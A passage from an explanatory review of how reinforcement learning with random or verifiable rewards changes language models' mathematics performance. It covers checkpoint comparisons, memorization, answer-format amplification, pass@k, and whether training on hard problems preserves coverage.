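Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. One came from the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a curated mixture that included task-focused data. Both then trained on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on artificial arithmetic problems:

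| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Gain of earlier checkpoint | Gain of later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more in both rows, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The result also fits the first section's suggestion that developers may add, late in base training, some of the directions that post-training reuses.

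The individual runs look much more like drift than the averages do. The best run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, far above its average gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage of training, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Mao and colleagues emphasize the best runs, but identifying the best run requires the correct answers, so only the averages measure what random rewards achieve on their own.

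They also replaced the training problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So random rewards greatly changed the model's mathematical performance only when the prompt included the instruction. This fits the theory that training on some outputs also changes other outputs that share tangent directions with them.

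Memorization may explain part of the original Qwen result. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. In Shao and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. But memorized answers can't explain the gains on Mao and colleagues' artificial problems.

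The baseline scores, measured before reinforcement learning, are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported baselines that differed from official or standardized ones. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could greatly raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's baseline score. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore only make up for a poor prompt.

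### Which pretrained habit wins

Only Qwen's developers know exactly what its models were pretrained on. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included three sets of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognizable format: TinyGSM has short Python solutions, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with PPO.

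In almost every run, the model soon wrote nearly all its answers in one of the pretrained formats, which is clear evidence of reuse. Because the pretraining mixtures were known, the experiments could also test whether the most common format becomes dominant, and often it doesn't. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched to TinyGSM within one pass through the training problems.

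The format that became dominant after post-training wasn't always the most accurate one either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model's initial mix of formats hardly changed. But the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant in post-training, although TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. In a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary language became dominant, although it started as the rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM.

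Neither frequency nor initial accuracy fully predicts which answer format reinforcement learning will amplify. The tangent kernel might be a better predictor. If answers in one format share many tangent directions, reinforcing one of them improves the others, and that format can overtake a more common one. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the kernel, but their models are small enough that doing so would be practical.

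The models also learned more than which format to choose. After training only on school problems, the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500.

### What pass@k measures

If reinforcement learning only amplifies old habits, a trained model should solve few problems that the base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

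pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Averaged over the two problems, its chance of finding a solution is 26% with one attempt (pass@1) and 96% with 128 attempts (pass@128). If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0.5%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 74%.

The best-known negative result is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Nguyen and colleagues summarize it as showing that RLVR can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve. *Echo Chamber* found a mild version of this effect in one of its 150-million-parameter models, where pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training even though pass@1 had improved.

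Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence for the view that post-training can add new abilities. In one study, a long run of reinforcement learning increased the number of artificial reasoning problems a model could solve, and in another, a model developed new strategies on extremely hard tasks. They argue that both views can be right, because the outcome depends on how well the base model already handles the task.

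### Easy problems, hard problems and forgetting

Their explanation is primacy bias, the tendency of early training to limit later learning. To control what a model learned first, they pretrained a small network on images of handwritten digits, making the frequency of the i-th most common digit proportional to i^−β. In their main comparison β was 1.2, so the most common digit made up about 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%. They then trained the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct classifications.

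The pretrained network lost coverage (pass@k) during reinforcement learning on common digits or on an even mixture, while a network that started from random weights did not. Training on rare digits first raised coverage, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. The network also learned the rare digits more slowly, which fits their lower overlap with the kernel, described earlier.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition problems for 512 steps, using either all the problems, only the easy ones or only the hard ones, and repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives pass@128 on three test sets:

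| Model and training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama, before training | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

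In every comparison, training on only the hard problems preserved coverage better than training on all problems. The evidence that it raises coverage above the starting model's is weak. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 was about one problem, Llama fell below its starting score on two of the three sets, and each result comes from a single run.

Qwen's overall pass@128 fell when its training on hard problems was extended to 2,048 steps, but it kept rising on the problems that the starting model had never solved. Part of any gain on such problems is an artefact of selection. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and if it does, it still has a 47% chance of solving the problem in the next 128 attempts. A second run of the starting model would be the right baseline. This artefact can't explain why the score kept rising during training, so the model was probably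 improving on these problems while getting worse at easier ones.

### Slow directions and closed ones

Hard problems resemble the slow directions in evolution, where selection has little variation to act on. When all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from it because the rewards are all the same. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 81% of such groups will contain at least one correct answer, but if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% will.

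A problem that a language model solves only once in a million attempts is, in practice, a closed direction, unless training on other problems happens to raise that rate. No problem is closed in the strict sense of having a success rate of exactly zero, because language models give every possible sequence of tokens some probability.

Pass@128 can't distinguish such a problem from an impossible one. If training raised the success rate on it to 1%, pass@128 would go from almost zero to 72%. One side of the dispute could call this a new ability and the other the amplification of an old one. Lucky guesses make the two even harder to tell apart. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing alone gives a pass@128 of 12%.

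Measuring how success rates on rarely solved problems change during training would be more informative than asking whether the model could solve them at all. This would require long training runs. Most of the experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters and lasted a few hundred steps or less, so they could easily have missed slow changes.
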